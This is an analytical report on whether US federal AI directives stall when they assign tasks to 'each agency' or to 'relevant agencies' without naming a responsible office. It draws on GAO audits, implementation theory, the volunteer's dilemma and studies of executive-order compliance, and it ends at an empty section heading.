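# Does Vague Assignment of Responsibility Stall Government AI Directives?

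## How AI directives assign work and who checks that it is done

Governments manage their own use of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through written instructions. A president, legislature or budget office tells agencies to list the AI systems they run, test the risky ones, or write rules for buying more. US agencies have received many such instructions since 2019. By July 2025 they were working under 94 that applied to the whole federal government or affected all of it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). GAO audits agencies for Congress and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce.

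Some of the 94 tasks belong to one named office. Others fall to "each agency", or to agencies that the drafters described but did not list. People often suspect that tasks without a named office stall because no one in particular is responsible for them. This is hard to test because the wording of a task rarely varies on its own. A named office may also have a firmer deadline, more staff or a closer overseer. Testing is also hard because "carried out" can mean anything from posting a spreadsheet on a website to switching off a system.

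### Orders, memoranda and statutes

Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) defines an executive order as an instruction from the president that requires executive branch officials to do something or to stop doing it. Officials obey because they work for the president, and nobody outside that chain of command can make them comply. The order on trustworthy AI that President Trump signed in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020) ends with the standard provision that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Another standard clause makes the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it provides no money of its own. The next president can cancel an order by signing a new one.

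The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies carry out the president's program and writes most government-wide AI policy. Its memoranda are letters from its director to the heads of agencies, worded as commands. The main one on AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), uses "must" throughout. OMB can also withdraw a memorandum quickly. It issued one pausing federal grants and loans on January 27, 2025 and rescinded it two days later, according to the White House list of memoranda.

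A statute lasts longer because only Congress can repeal it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies buy and use AI and to update it every two years for a decade. A new director can rewrite the memorandum but cannot legally leave agencies without one. The work can still run late. Congress gave OMB 180 days to publish a draft, but almost three years later GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) still listed the guidance as unfinished.

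The series starts with Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which President Trump promoted AI research and told certain agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI and required each agency to list its AI uses every year in an AI use case inventory. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month and wrote the inventory into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies more than 100 tasks. OMB followed with a memorandum on governing AI, M-24-10, in March 2024 and one on buying it that September. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, in a second order that month, called for an AI action plan and a revision of both memoranda. OMB replaced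 them in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22, and the White House published the plan in July.

M-25-21 remains the main rulebook for how civilian agencies use AI. OMB listed no replacement for it through June 2026, and OMB's memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers agencies back to its requirements. Trump's two earlier orders also remain in effect, and GAO counted their tasks among the current ones in 2025. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), issued in June 2026, covers cybersecurity and the most capable new models. A presidential memorandum from the same month covers AI in national security agencies, whose security systems are outside the scope of M-25-21. In September 2026, Trump told all departments and agencies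 to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that legal definitions are unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

### Who receives the task

Two more offices appear often in these texts. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, also issues AI guidance. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) covers its most recent guidance, which is on hiring. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates federal research.

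The clearest way to assign a task is to name one office. The 2019 order gave "the OMB Director" 180 days to send all agencies a memorandum on regulating AI. The director had to work "in coordination with" the heads of OSTP and two White House policy councils, and to consult "any other relevant agencies" of the director's choosing. In these orders, "relevant" usually describes those helping a named lead. None of the orders of 2019, 2020 and June 2026 assigns a whole task to "relevant agencies" alone.

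Drafters can also assign a task to several named officials. Under the 2019 order, six officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the head of NASA, were to give AI work priority on government supercomputers. Drafters can also assign a task to every agency, as the 2020 order did with "each agency shall prepare an inventory". The last option is to describe a category. The 2019 order required plans from "implementing agencies that also have regulatory authorities", so each agency has to work out whether it fits that description.

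The way a directive addresses agencies does not determine whether their task is joint or parallel. Agencies with a joint task must produce one result together, while agencies with a parallel task each produce their own, so one agency's failure leaves the others' work intact. A directive can assign either kind of task to a list of named offices, as these five examples show.

| Task | Who must do it | Kind | Deadline |
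|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on regulating AI (2019) | The OMB Director | One office, one product | 180 days |
| Priority for AI on government supercomputers (2019) | Six named officials | Parallel | None |
| Plans for regulating AI (2019) | Implementing agencies with regulatory authorities | Parallel | 180 days after OMB's memorandum |
| AI use case inventory (2020) | "Each agency" | Parallel | 180 days after guidance on the format, then yearly |
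| Benchmark for the hacking ability of AI models (2026) | Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Joint | 60 days |

Tasks assigned to many agencies at once look worse than they are if they count as done only when every agency complies. Suppose each of 23 agencies has a 90% chance of filing on time, independently of the rest. The chance that all 23 file on time is then only about 9% (0.9^23 ≈ 0.09), even though each agency is as reliable as a single named office with a 90% chance. A fair comparison is between the share of agencies that filed and the share of named-office tasks that got done.

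Two of the deadlines in the table start only when another office finishes its work. For the inventory, the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of the agencies' technology chiefs, first had 60 days to publish the format. If the council is late, every agency is late, and counting the delay against "each agency" would blame the wrong office.

A directive can assign work to a whole class of agencies and still be precise. M-25-21 ends with a table of eleven actions that lists who must do each one and by when. Eight are assigned to "each agency", two to the CFO Act agencies (the 24 largest departments and agencies, named after the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990) and one to OMB.

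### What "vague" can mean

Coverage is unclear when an agency cannot tell whether a task applies to it, and general wording does not always cause this. In the 2020 order, "each agency" means every agency that meets a US Code definition, except the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and any agency with no AI uses of the relevant kind. A lawyer can work out from the text which agencies are covered. M-25-21 includes the independent regulators, so "each agency" covers more agencies in 2025 than in 2020. The text of the 2019 order, by contrast, does not identify the "implementing agencies", because it left that choice to the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, a White House committee. The director of OSTP is one co-chair, and according to GAO, the other position passes to a different agency every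 year.

A joint task can also lack a lead. Executive Order 14409 requires the Secretaries of the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security to build the benchmark together and design a voluntary framework for early access to new models. It puts none of the three in charge, although the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The 2019 order did name a lead for its plan on technical standards, stating that "NIST shall lead the development of this plan". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Summaries can make an assignment look vaguer than it is. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, assigns the early-access framework to "the Federal government" without naming the three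 secretaries.

The third kind of vagueness is inside the agency, where no particular official may be answerable for a task. The phrase "each agency shall" binds the agency, and formally its head, but does not specify who must do the work. The 2020 order gave agencies 30 days to specify "the responsible official(s)", which allowed them to divide the role among several people. M-25-21 is stricter. It requires each agency head to designate one chief AI officer, whose duties include keeping the inventory, and to notify OMB within 30 days if the post becomes vacant. It also directs agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of particular AI uses, so the official responsible for the inventory need not be responsible for each system listed in it.

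Naming a responsible office does not make a vague task clear. Executive Order 14409 gives the Secretary of War 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the department's systems through "appropriate and expeditious action", but it does not require the secretary to produce a document or anything else that an auditor could ask to see.

### Filed, complete, effective

Auditors and researchers who report that agencies "complied" may mean quite different things. A task is filed when the product exists, such as an inventory posted on a website. It is complete when the product meets the instructions, with every required field filled in for every entry. It is effective when it changes what the agency does. The number of agencies that reach each level can differ widely. In GAO's 2023 audit, 20 agencies had reported AI uses, but only five had given comprehensive information on each use.

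The 2020 order required agencies to check the AI they already used against its principles and, within 120 days of finishing the inventory, to write plans to fix or retire whatever fell short. But agencies only had to "strive" to carry out the plans, "subject to existing resource levels". M-25-21 is stricter about AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using such a system if it does not meet the minimum safeguards.

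Checking starts inside the agency. Under the 2020 order, each agency's responsible officials approved its plans. Under M-25-21, agencies must send their inventories and compliance plans to OMB and post them publicly, so journalists and academics can count them. For an agency that neither uses nor expects to use AI, the compliance plan can simply be a written statement saying so.

GAO checks compliance later, from outside the agencies. For its 2023 audit, it picked 18 requirements from one statute, two executive orders and an OMB memorandum, then asked agencies for evidence on each. It graded a requirement as fully implemented if the evidence satisfied all of its criteria, partially implemented if it satisfied some, and not implemented if it satisfied none. Those grades mostly measure whether something is filed or complete. An inventory requirement could be graded fully implemented even if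 nobody at the agency ever used the inventory. The audit covered 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, leaving out Defense, which GAO had audited separately. It provides little evidence about how smaller agencies fared.

GAO conducted its earlier review from April 2022 to December 2023 and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations. OMB declined to meet with GAO's auditors for their 2025 review.

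## Why a task given to many agencies might stall, and why it might not

Counts of completed tasks don't explain why agencies left others undone. Scholars have given several reasons why shared work tends to stall, drawing on moral philosophy, a study of one disappointing jobs program, and game theory. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and critics have answered most of them.

### Blame after a failure and incentive before it

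The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the best-known argument "the problem of many hands." In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to each decision of modern government, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the same essay, reprinted as *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he observed that most writers on the ethics of office had pictured a solitary leader facing a hard choice.

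When many people contribute to a bad result, the usual response is to blame whoever was in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both habits distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed holding officials personally responsible if they helped cause the result and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Officials often have an excuse for each part of that test. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects one of the most common, "If I don't do it, someone else will." This is often true in a large organization, but if it excused one official it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if the official was neither negligent nor deliberately uninformed. A directive that is vague about who must act gives agencies both excuses. An agency that shares a task can say that it expected another agency to do the work,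 and if coverage is unclear, an agency can say that it did not know the task applied to it.

Thompson also wants the result to be specified precisely. No individual caused all the environmental harm from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but investigators can find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. By the same reasoning, the order to "prioritize" cyber defense creates little responsibility, even though it names a cabinet secretary, because it doesn't specify a precise result.

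*Public Accountability* (Bovens 2005) describes four ways to assign blame when many people were involved. A court or auditor can hold the whole organization liable, but the public treasury pays the fine and the organization may not change. It can hold the person at the top liable, which is simple, but information reaches the top late and incomplete. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which is rarely fair outside small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each official by their own actions, which is the most precise method but assumes that officials had enough freedom to act differently. A directive that says "each agency shall" leaves overseers mostly with the first two methods.

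The arguments so far concern blame after something has gone wrong. To conclude that work will go undone in the first place, one must also claim that officials try less hard when they expect nobody to trace a failure to them. Bovens supports part of this claim, arguing that accountability also prevents failures because managers who have had to explain themselves learn the standard and expect stricter questions next time. His book *The Quest for Responsibility* distinguishes passive responsibility, or answering for what went wrong, from active responsibility, or acting well beforehand. Thompson also connected blame to inaction in 2017, writing that "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". He proposes appointing particular people to watch over how an organization works and blaming them if they do not fix its faults. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*,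 a study of Swedish funders of clinical research, applies the argument to implementation, suggesting that a collective responsibility to put results into practice may become nobody's.

The incentive argument holds only if someone will question the responsible office. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone feels obliged to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a legislature or a superior, which can ask questions and pass judgment. Naming an office in a directive identifies who must explain, but does not ensure that any forum will ask it to do so.

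### The arithmetic of joint action

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky asked how likely a shared program is to get done at all. Their book *Implementation* (1973) is about a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California, that fell far short of its promises. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later review of the book, they blamed most of the trouble on "the complexity of joint action". The program needed approvals from many participants, who then had to keep their agreements.

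A program that needs many agreements can fail even if each one is very likely, because the probabilities multiply, as in the example of 23 agencies that must all file on time. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland. If the agreements were independent and each had a 99% chance, the chance of getting all 70 was about 49% (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). At 95% each, it falls to about 3%.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements are not independent and that a refusal is seldom final. Officials can ask again or bundle several approvals into one negotiation. They can also win over a few important participants first, so that the rest find it easier to join, or shrink the program until it needs fewer approvals. These calculations for 70 agreements, each with a 95% chance of approval, show that each tactic greatly changes the odds.

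| What officials do | Chance that the program gets every agreement |
|---|---|
| Ask once for each agreement | 3% |
| Ask a second time after any refusal, at the same odds | 84% |
| Ask up to three times | 99% |
| Bundle the 70 agreements into 10 packages, each at 95% | 60% |
| Win the first 10 at 95%, which lifts the other 60 to 99.9% | 56% |
| Shrink the program so that it needs only 20 agreements | 36% |

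Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used, and concluded that their model fits only one special case of how programs proceed. He also suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, in which case cutting participants could do harm.

Given these replies, the original figures can't be used to estimate how often shared programs fail. But each approval that a task really needs, and that officials get only one chance to win, still lowers the odds of success. Naming one office does not reduce the number of approvals, so that office can face the same problem as a committee. The OMB Director, for example, was named to write the memorandum on regulating AI but still had to coordinate with three other officials.

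### When one agency's effort is enough

Some joint tasks need only one agency to do the work. If one agency writes a shared testing guide, every agency can use it, so each may wait for another to write it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described this situation as a game and connected it to "diffusion of responsibility", an idea from John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 research on bystanders in emergencies.

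In the game, each of *N* players receives a benefit *U* if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Acting has a cost *K*, which is smaller than *U*. The players choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. A player does best by acting if nobody else does, and by holding back otherwise.

Identical players who cannot coordinate settle on acting with a certain probability. At that probability, acting and waiting must be equally good, since otherwise every player would switch to the better option. Acting yields *U* − *K* for certain. Waiting yields *U* unless all the other players wait too. If each player waits with probability *q*, the two options are equal when

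*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), and therefore *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

Diekmann (1993) gives the same formula for *q*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*. The results below assume that the burden of acting is a fifth of what an agency gains.

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that none acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 24 | 7% | 19% |

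Adding agencies makes each one so much less likely to act that the chance of total inaction rises. This agrees with the economist Mancur Olson's claim, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups are less likely to provide even a little of a shared good. But most of the increase comes from the first few added agencies. The chance of total inaction can never rise above *K*/*U*, here 20%, so going from 10 agencies to 24 hardly changes it. The ratio *K*/*U* matters much more. If *K* is half of *U*, the chance that no agency acts is 25% with two agencies and 46% with ten.

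The game also has stable outcomes in which one particular player acts and the rest wait, but Diekmann notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination. Naming an office provides that coordination. When the 2019 order put NIST in charge of the plan on technical standards, other agencies had no reason to start rival plans, and NIST could not count on anyone else to write one. Naming an office works without any threat of punishment, which matters for orders that no outsider can enforce. This is the strongest theoretical argument for doing it. However, if doing the task would leave the named office worse off than not doing it, the office will do nothing unless someone makes inaction worse for it.

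In the original game players cannot see each other's choices, but agencies often can. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) found that players who can watch each other must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer. Among agencies, this waiting would show up as delay. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) found that inaction becomes more likely as the group grows, even when only one of the volunteers has to do the work. This would be the situation if the White House asked for volunteers and picked one agency.

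*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) studies a version of the game in which the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more players volunteer. If the cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to produce the shared good, even though each member has less incentive to help. Agencies that can split the work on a guide may therefore do better in a large group than we would expect from the original game.

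None of this applies to a parallel task. The Department of Energy cannot file an AI use case inventory for the Department of Education, so Education gains nothing by waiting. The game also does not fit a joint task that needs a contribution from everyone. The benchmark that Executive Order 14409 assigned to three secretaries could fit the game or be a joint task. If one department could build it alone, the risk is that all three wait. If each department has knowledge the others lack, the risk is the one Pressman and Wildavsky described.

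### Shared credit

In other joint tasks, every agency's effort improves the result, but an overseer sees only the finished product. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed this problem for firms. Suppose three agencies share equally in the value of a report. An extra week's work by one of them would add $90,000 to that value and cost that agency $40,000. The government would gain $50,000 overall, but the agency would receive only $30,000, so it skips the week. No agreement that divides the whole value among the members can give all of them the right incentive, because a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

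Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who does not have to pay out everything the team produces. For example, the outsider could reward every member if the report meets a set standard and nobody if it falls short. Each member would then risk its whole reward by slacking. Rasmusen (1987) restates the theorem.

A joint task can succeed without a lead agency if someone above the agencies is willing to penalize all of them at once. That is harder in government than in a firm, since the public suffers when an agency loses money. Free-riding also disappears if the overseer can see and reward each agency's contribution separately, as OMB can when every agency files its own inventory.

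### Spare offices as insurance

Martin Landau, a political scientist, argued in 1969 that overlap between agencies protects against the failure of any one of them. If each office fails 20% of the time and the offices work independently, two will both fail only 4% of the time, and ten will all fail about once in ten million tries. On this view, a president who cares about a task should give it to several agencies and tolerate some duplication.

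The insurance calculation assumes that each agency works just as hard when others have the same job. In the volunteer's dilemma, each agency counts on the others and does less as their number grows. If two agencies each act 80% of the time, both arguments give a 4% chance that neither does. With ten agencies, the insurance calculation puts the chance that none acts near zero, while the volunteer's dilemma puts it at 17%. The insurance argument better describes agencies that fail through bad luck or lack of skill, and the dilemma better describes those that could do the task but would rather leave it to others.

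*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make and may want a different policy from their political superior. Earlier work had treated what agencies do as fixed. In Ting's model, giving a task to several agencies can help the superior when none of them shares the superior's aims. It helps less if even one agency is close to those aims, and free-riding may then make several agencies less effective than one. For a president, the practical advice is to find out whether any office wants the job and, if one does, to give it the task alone.

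Overlap among agencies is not always deliberate. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, relates it to the way Congress divides subjects among its committees. A task may go to several agencies because a different committee oversees each one, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the drafters wanted a backup in case one agency failed.

### How a single office can fail

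A single office can hold up everyone who depends on it. The deadline for agencies' regulatory plans, for example, was counted from the date of an OMB memorandum, so OMB could delay the plans by issuing it late. A named office may also lack power over the people whose help it needs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a national commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies, but Thompson points out that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. He argues that an overseer needs both independence and knowledge, and that these can conflict because the people who know an organization best often depend on friends inside it.

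The 2010 oil spill supports both sides of the argument. Several agencies oversaw offshore drilling and none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster. But the main regulator had a clear job, and it still granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations, partly because of corruption and partly because it had to promote drilling as well as keep it safe. The government responded by splitting the agency into three. Thompson admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but he thinks it can work if each new office has a precise duty that does not conflict with its other interests.

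The head of a named office can become a scapegoat. Bovens gives the example of Derek Lewis, who ran the British prison service. Lewis met almost all the performance targets in his contract but lost his job after a politically embarrassing escape by Irish Republican Army prisoners. Bovens warns that managers treated this way learn to avoid risks and pass responsibility to others. An official responsible for AI might reasonably conclude that approving nothing is safer than approving a useful system that could go wrong.

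Even mild scrutiny can make decisions worse. Bovens describes a 1978 experiment in which the psychologists Adelberg and Batson asked people to divide scholarship money among needy students when there was too little for everyone. People who knew they would have to justify their choices gave each student roughly the same amount, which was easier to defend but left most with too little to stay in school. People who expected no questions gave enough to the neediest and nothing to the rest. An office under scrutiny could likewise file a document that satisfies its auditors without changing how the agency works.

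In a review of many experiments on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more carefully when they learn early on that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they reach a decision and whose views they do not know. Their thinking gets worse when the audience cares only about the outcome. A named office's work may therefore depend on who checks it and what they ask to see.

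### What to expect from "relevant agencies"

The arguments lead to different predictions when a directive gives a task to "relevant agencies" without naming a lead.

| Argument | Joint task | Parallel task |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Stalls if officials expect nobody to trace a failure to them | Stalls where an agency can plausibly say that it was not covered |
| Joint action | Gets less likely with each approval that officials have one chance to win | Unaffected, unless each agency's product needs outside approval |
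| Volunteer's dilemma | Can stall if one agency could do the whole task, more often when the task is costly | Unaffected |
| Free-riding in teams | Gets done, but with too little effort from each agency | Unaffected if an overseer can see each agency's product |
| Redundancy | Gets done more often than by one office, if the agencies keep up their effort | Unaffected, since no agency can file for another |

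The predicted problems mostly affect joint tasks. If the directive names a lead and "relevant agencies" only help, as in most of the AI orders, the volunteer's dilemma largely disappears because everyone knows who must start. The lead still needs approvals, possibly from every agency it consults.

In theory, the main danger for parallel tasks is that agencies won't know whether they are covered. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a task applies to it and a 50% chance that anyone would notice if it did nothing. Its expected penalty for doing nothing is then only 15% of the full penalty (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), and it will skip the task if the work is a greater burden than that. Appointing a lead agency would not change this calculation unless the lead also told the others whether they were covered. A published list of the covered agencies would remove that uncertainty. For agencies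 on the list, the expected penalty would rise from 15% to 50% of the full penalty, even if nobody checked more often.

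## What studies of other mandates have measured

Researchers have studied which instructions from presidents and Congress agencies follow, using a record that began long before AI directives. They mostly examined whether an instruction was clear, came with money or had a deadline, and few examined who received the task. Their results help show how much of a named office's success could come from clarity, funding and deadlines rather than from being named.

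### Clear instructions and new money

Montjoy and O'Toole (1979), in *Toward a Theory of Policy Implementation*, argued that an agency's response depends on whether a mandate is specific and whether it brings new resources. Changing what staff do every day takes money and time, so an agency with neither to spare will keep its existing routines unless someone pays for the change. A vague mandate also lets the agency's leaders decide what it means.

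A mandate can be vague or specific, and funded or unfunded, which gives four kinds. If it is vague but funded, leaders are likely to use the money for their own goals. If it is specific and funded, they are likely to do what it asks after some start-up trouble. If it is vague and unfunded, they are likely to do little and claim that their existing work already complies. Specific but unfunded mandates are the hard case. An agency with more specific orders than it can carry out has to choose among them, so adding orders can give it more freedom, even though each one seems to leave it no choice.

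To see whether real cases fit, Montjoy and O'Toole drew 191 GAO reports from a university library. They discarded 133, mostly because GAO had not described a problem with a mandate or had said too little about it. The other 58 reports contained 79 problems. Of these, 35 concerned the effect on the public rather than how the agency carried out the work, 20 arose between agencies, and 24 arose inside a single agency. They sorted only the last 24.

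| Mandate | Cases | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, new money | 7 | Four agencies pursued their own goals, three did little |
| Specific, new money | 6 | Five agencies acted, some after a slow start; one had mixed results, partly for lack of staff |
| Vague, no new money | 4 | Little or no new activity |
| Specific, no new money | 7 | Agencies gave the work low priority or kept much of their old routine |

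One of the clearest failures occurred under a law that left no doubt about who was responsible. The law, passed in 1970, directed the Department of the Interior to develop a long-term policy on nonfuel minerals but provided no money. Interior answered that all its programs already furthered such a policy, and several officials told GAO that their work had not changed.

Another vague, unfunded mandate was an executive order that called for agencies to set up programs to help their employees advance. GAO checked how 19 agencies had responded and found that ten had no significant program and the other nine had done too little. This was a parallel task, with each agency responsible for its own program, so the volunteer's dilemma did not arise, but vagueness and lack of money might explain the result.

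The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration had funds for an education program, but its mandate was vague and its leaders disagreed, and it delayed for years. Between 1968 and 1973 it went through at least four major staff and administrative changes, each of which put a different person in charge overall. A large program can also lack money for the work its mandate requires. The Department of Housing and Urban Development spent $1.3 billion on one rent subsidy program, but the program gave field offices no funds to monitor tenants and landlords. The offices that answered GAO's questions had made only 42% of their required visits.

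GAO seldom investigates work that is going well, so almost all of these cases involve trouble. They can suggest which kind of trouble goes with which kind of mandate, but not how often each kind of mandate fails. Montjoy and O'Toole also relied on GAO's descriptions of the mandates and sorted the cases knowing what they expected to find. They called the work exploratory and ran no statistical tests.

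They advised writing a specific mandate and funding it properly, but noted that an agency often sets up a new unit for such a mandate, which adds another body to coordinate. In *Interorganizational Policy Implementation*, O'Toole and Montjoy (1984) took up the problems between agencies that they had set aside earlier. They blamed these problems partly on a lack of attention to coordination and a lack of incentives for it. A special coordinating unit might help, but it might also fragment the government further. The paper is theoretical, so it does not measure how often a lead agency solves the problem.

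### Naming an agency in an executive order

The political scientist Joshua Kennedy came much closer to testing the assignment of responsibility. In *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen* (2014), he traced how ten agencies responded to executive orders. His summary of the results, *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control* (2014), covers 1989 to 2011. He counted a response only if the agency published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority.

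| What the order does | Chance that an agency responds |
|---|---|
| Neither names the agency nor asks for a rule | About 2.5% |
| Names the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Names the agency and asks for a rule | More than 67% |

Naming the agency more than triples the chance of a response, but asking for a definite product multiplies it by about 14. Naming adds 6 percentage points when the order does not ask for a rule and 32 when it does. Yet it multiplies the odds (the chance of a response divided by the chance of none) by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 3.6 and 3.8. Common statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes assume that each factor multiplies the odds by a constant, so the larger percentage-point increase could come from the model and would not show that the two factors reinforce each other.

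The more serious difficulty is that presidents name the agencies they want something from. An order on school safety is likely to name the Department of Education and unlikely to name the Department of Energy, which would have nothing to do under it. Suppose that an order concerns 85% of the agencies it names and 25% of those it does not, and that an agency with something to do responds 10% of the time either way. The response rates would then be 8.5% and 2.5%, as in Kennedy's results, even though naming had no effect on any agency's effort. Naming probably does have a positive effect, since a named agency cannot easily say it did not know the order applied to it, but the published figures do not show how large that effect is.

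Kennedy points out that many orders require no rule, such as those that set up temporary advisory committees, so the low starting rate of 2.5% does not mean that agencies ignore nearly everything presidents tell them. His measure also misses most of what the AI directives ask for, such as inventories and compliance plans, which are not rules. An agency could have done everything in the 2020 order on AI and still have counted as unresponsive.

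Kennedy also found that agencies responded less to the same kind of order when their heads were ideologically further from the president or when they had a larger share of political appointees. He suggests that appointees chosen for loyalty may be less competent managers, but he calls this speculation. An agency's general ideological leaning made no noticeable difference, and neither did the number of sub-agencies it divided its work among.

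*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) used the same kind of measure on 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. It found that agencies were more likely to respond when the directive was specific and when they had the capacity to comply. This agrees with what Montjoy and O'Toole had inferred from two dozen cases. But a specific directive probably makes clear both who must act and what they must produce, so this result does not separate the effects of the two.

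Kennedy and Rudalevige also asked whether agencies respond better to orders they helped write. Helping to write an order made little difference on its own. But agencies with more protection from presidential control responded less than others when the White House drafted an order without them. That could matter for AI policy, because OMB's 2025 memorandum applies to independent regulators that the 2020 order exempted.

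### Deadlines

Some tasks assigned to named offices also have deadlines, and the deadline may be the reason the work gets done. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared how long agencies took to complete regulations with and without deadlines, and found that deadlines generally make agencies faster, but only modestly. According to Porat, in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, the difference they found was statistically significant.

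Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, and that a handful of agencies receive most of them. An important rule may get more staff, which would exaggerate the deadline's effect, but it may also be harder to write, which would hide some of the effect. We cannot tell from the figures which bias is larger.

Agencies often miss even deadlines written into law, including more than 1,400 of those set between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. Such totals depend on what agencies record. The think tank R Street (2015) counted statutory deadlines in the government's published agenda of regulations but left out rules with insufficient information. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which covers rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, treats lateness as a management problem, in which managers with limited capacity must work out what is politically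 feasible and decide which rules can wait. Montjoy and O'Toole expected the same choice from agencies with too many specific orders.

Deadlines can also make the work worse. Carpenter and Grimmer, in a study Porat reviews, found that the Food and Drug Administration reviewed drugs faster under deadlines because it spent less time on analysis. It was also more likely to approve drugs that it should have rejected, and it delayed other work to make room. Shapiro and Morrall scored the Environmental Protection Agency's analyses of its rules and found that quality rose with the time available. Gersen and O'Connell noticed that agencies under a deadline more often issued interim final rules, which depart from the usual process of inviting public comment before a rule is settled. A deadline may therefore raise the number of tasks filed without raising the number that are effective, and looking only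 at tasks with deadlines will miss the work that agencies postponed to meet them.

Most of the deadlines in these studies come from statutes, and people harmed by an agency's delay can sometimes sue. A court may then set its own deadline, which is much harder to ignore. If deadlines that courts can enforce speed agencies up only modestly, a deadline in an executive order probably does less, unless someone in the White House keeps asking about it.

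### A responsible person inside a firm

Researchers can rarely use government records to compare organizations that put someone in charge of a goal with organizations that tried something else. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) made that comparison for diversity programs at US companies, using federal data on the workforces of 708 private establishments from 1971 to 2002. Some employers had made particular people responsible for diversity, through a staff position or a task force. Others had tried to reduce managers' bias with training and feedback, or to make women and minority employees less isolated through networks and mentors.

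Making someone responsible led to the broadest gains in the share of women and minorities in management, while training and feedback did the least. Training worked better in organizations that had made someone responsible. A manager who has to answer for the result has a reason to check whether the other programs are being used, which fits Bovens's account of accountability.

The study measures who holds management jobs, so it gives evidence about effects rather than paperwork. Few studies of government mandates do this. It also covers three decades, long enough to compare the same workplace before and after a change. But the employers chose their own programs. An executive who appoints a diversity manager may already care more about diversity than one who buys a training course, and the appointee may come with a budget and staff. Some of the gain could come from that commitment and those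 resources.

The result carries over to government only in part. It is most relevant to the chief AI officer, who is responsible for a subject within one organization. It is weak evidence on whether a president should give a job to one agency or to twenty, because no company in the data was waiting for another company to act. A chief executive can also back the responsible manager with pay, promotion and orders to other managers, while an agency that leads a joint task usually has no such power over the other agencies. A company can count its managers every year and see whether the share has changed, but few AI directives set a goal so easy to count.

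### One cybersecurity order, two kinds of assignment

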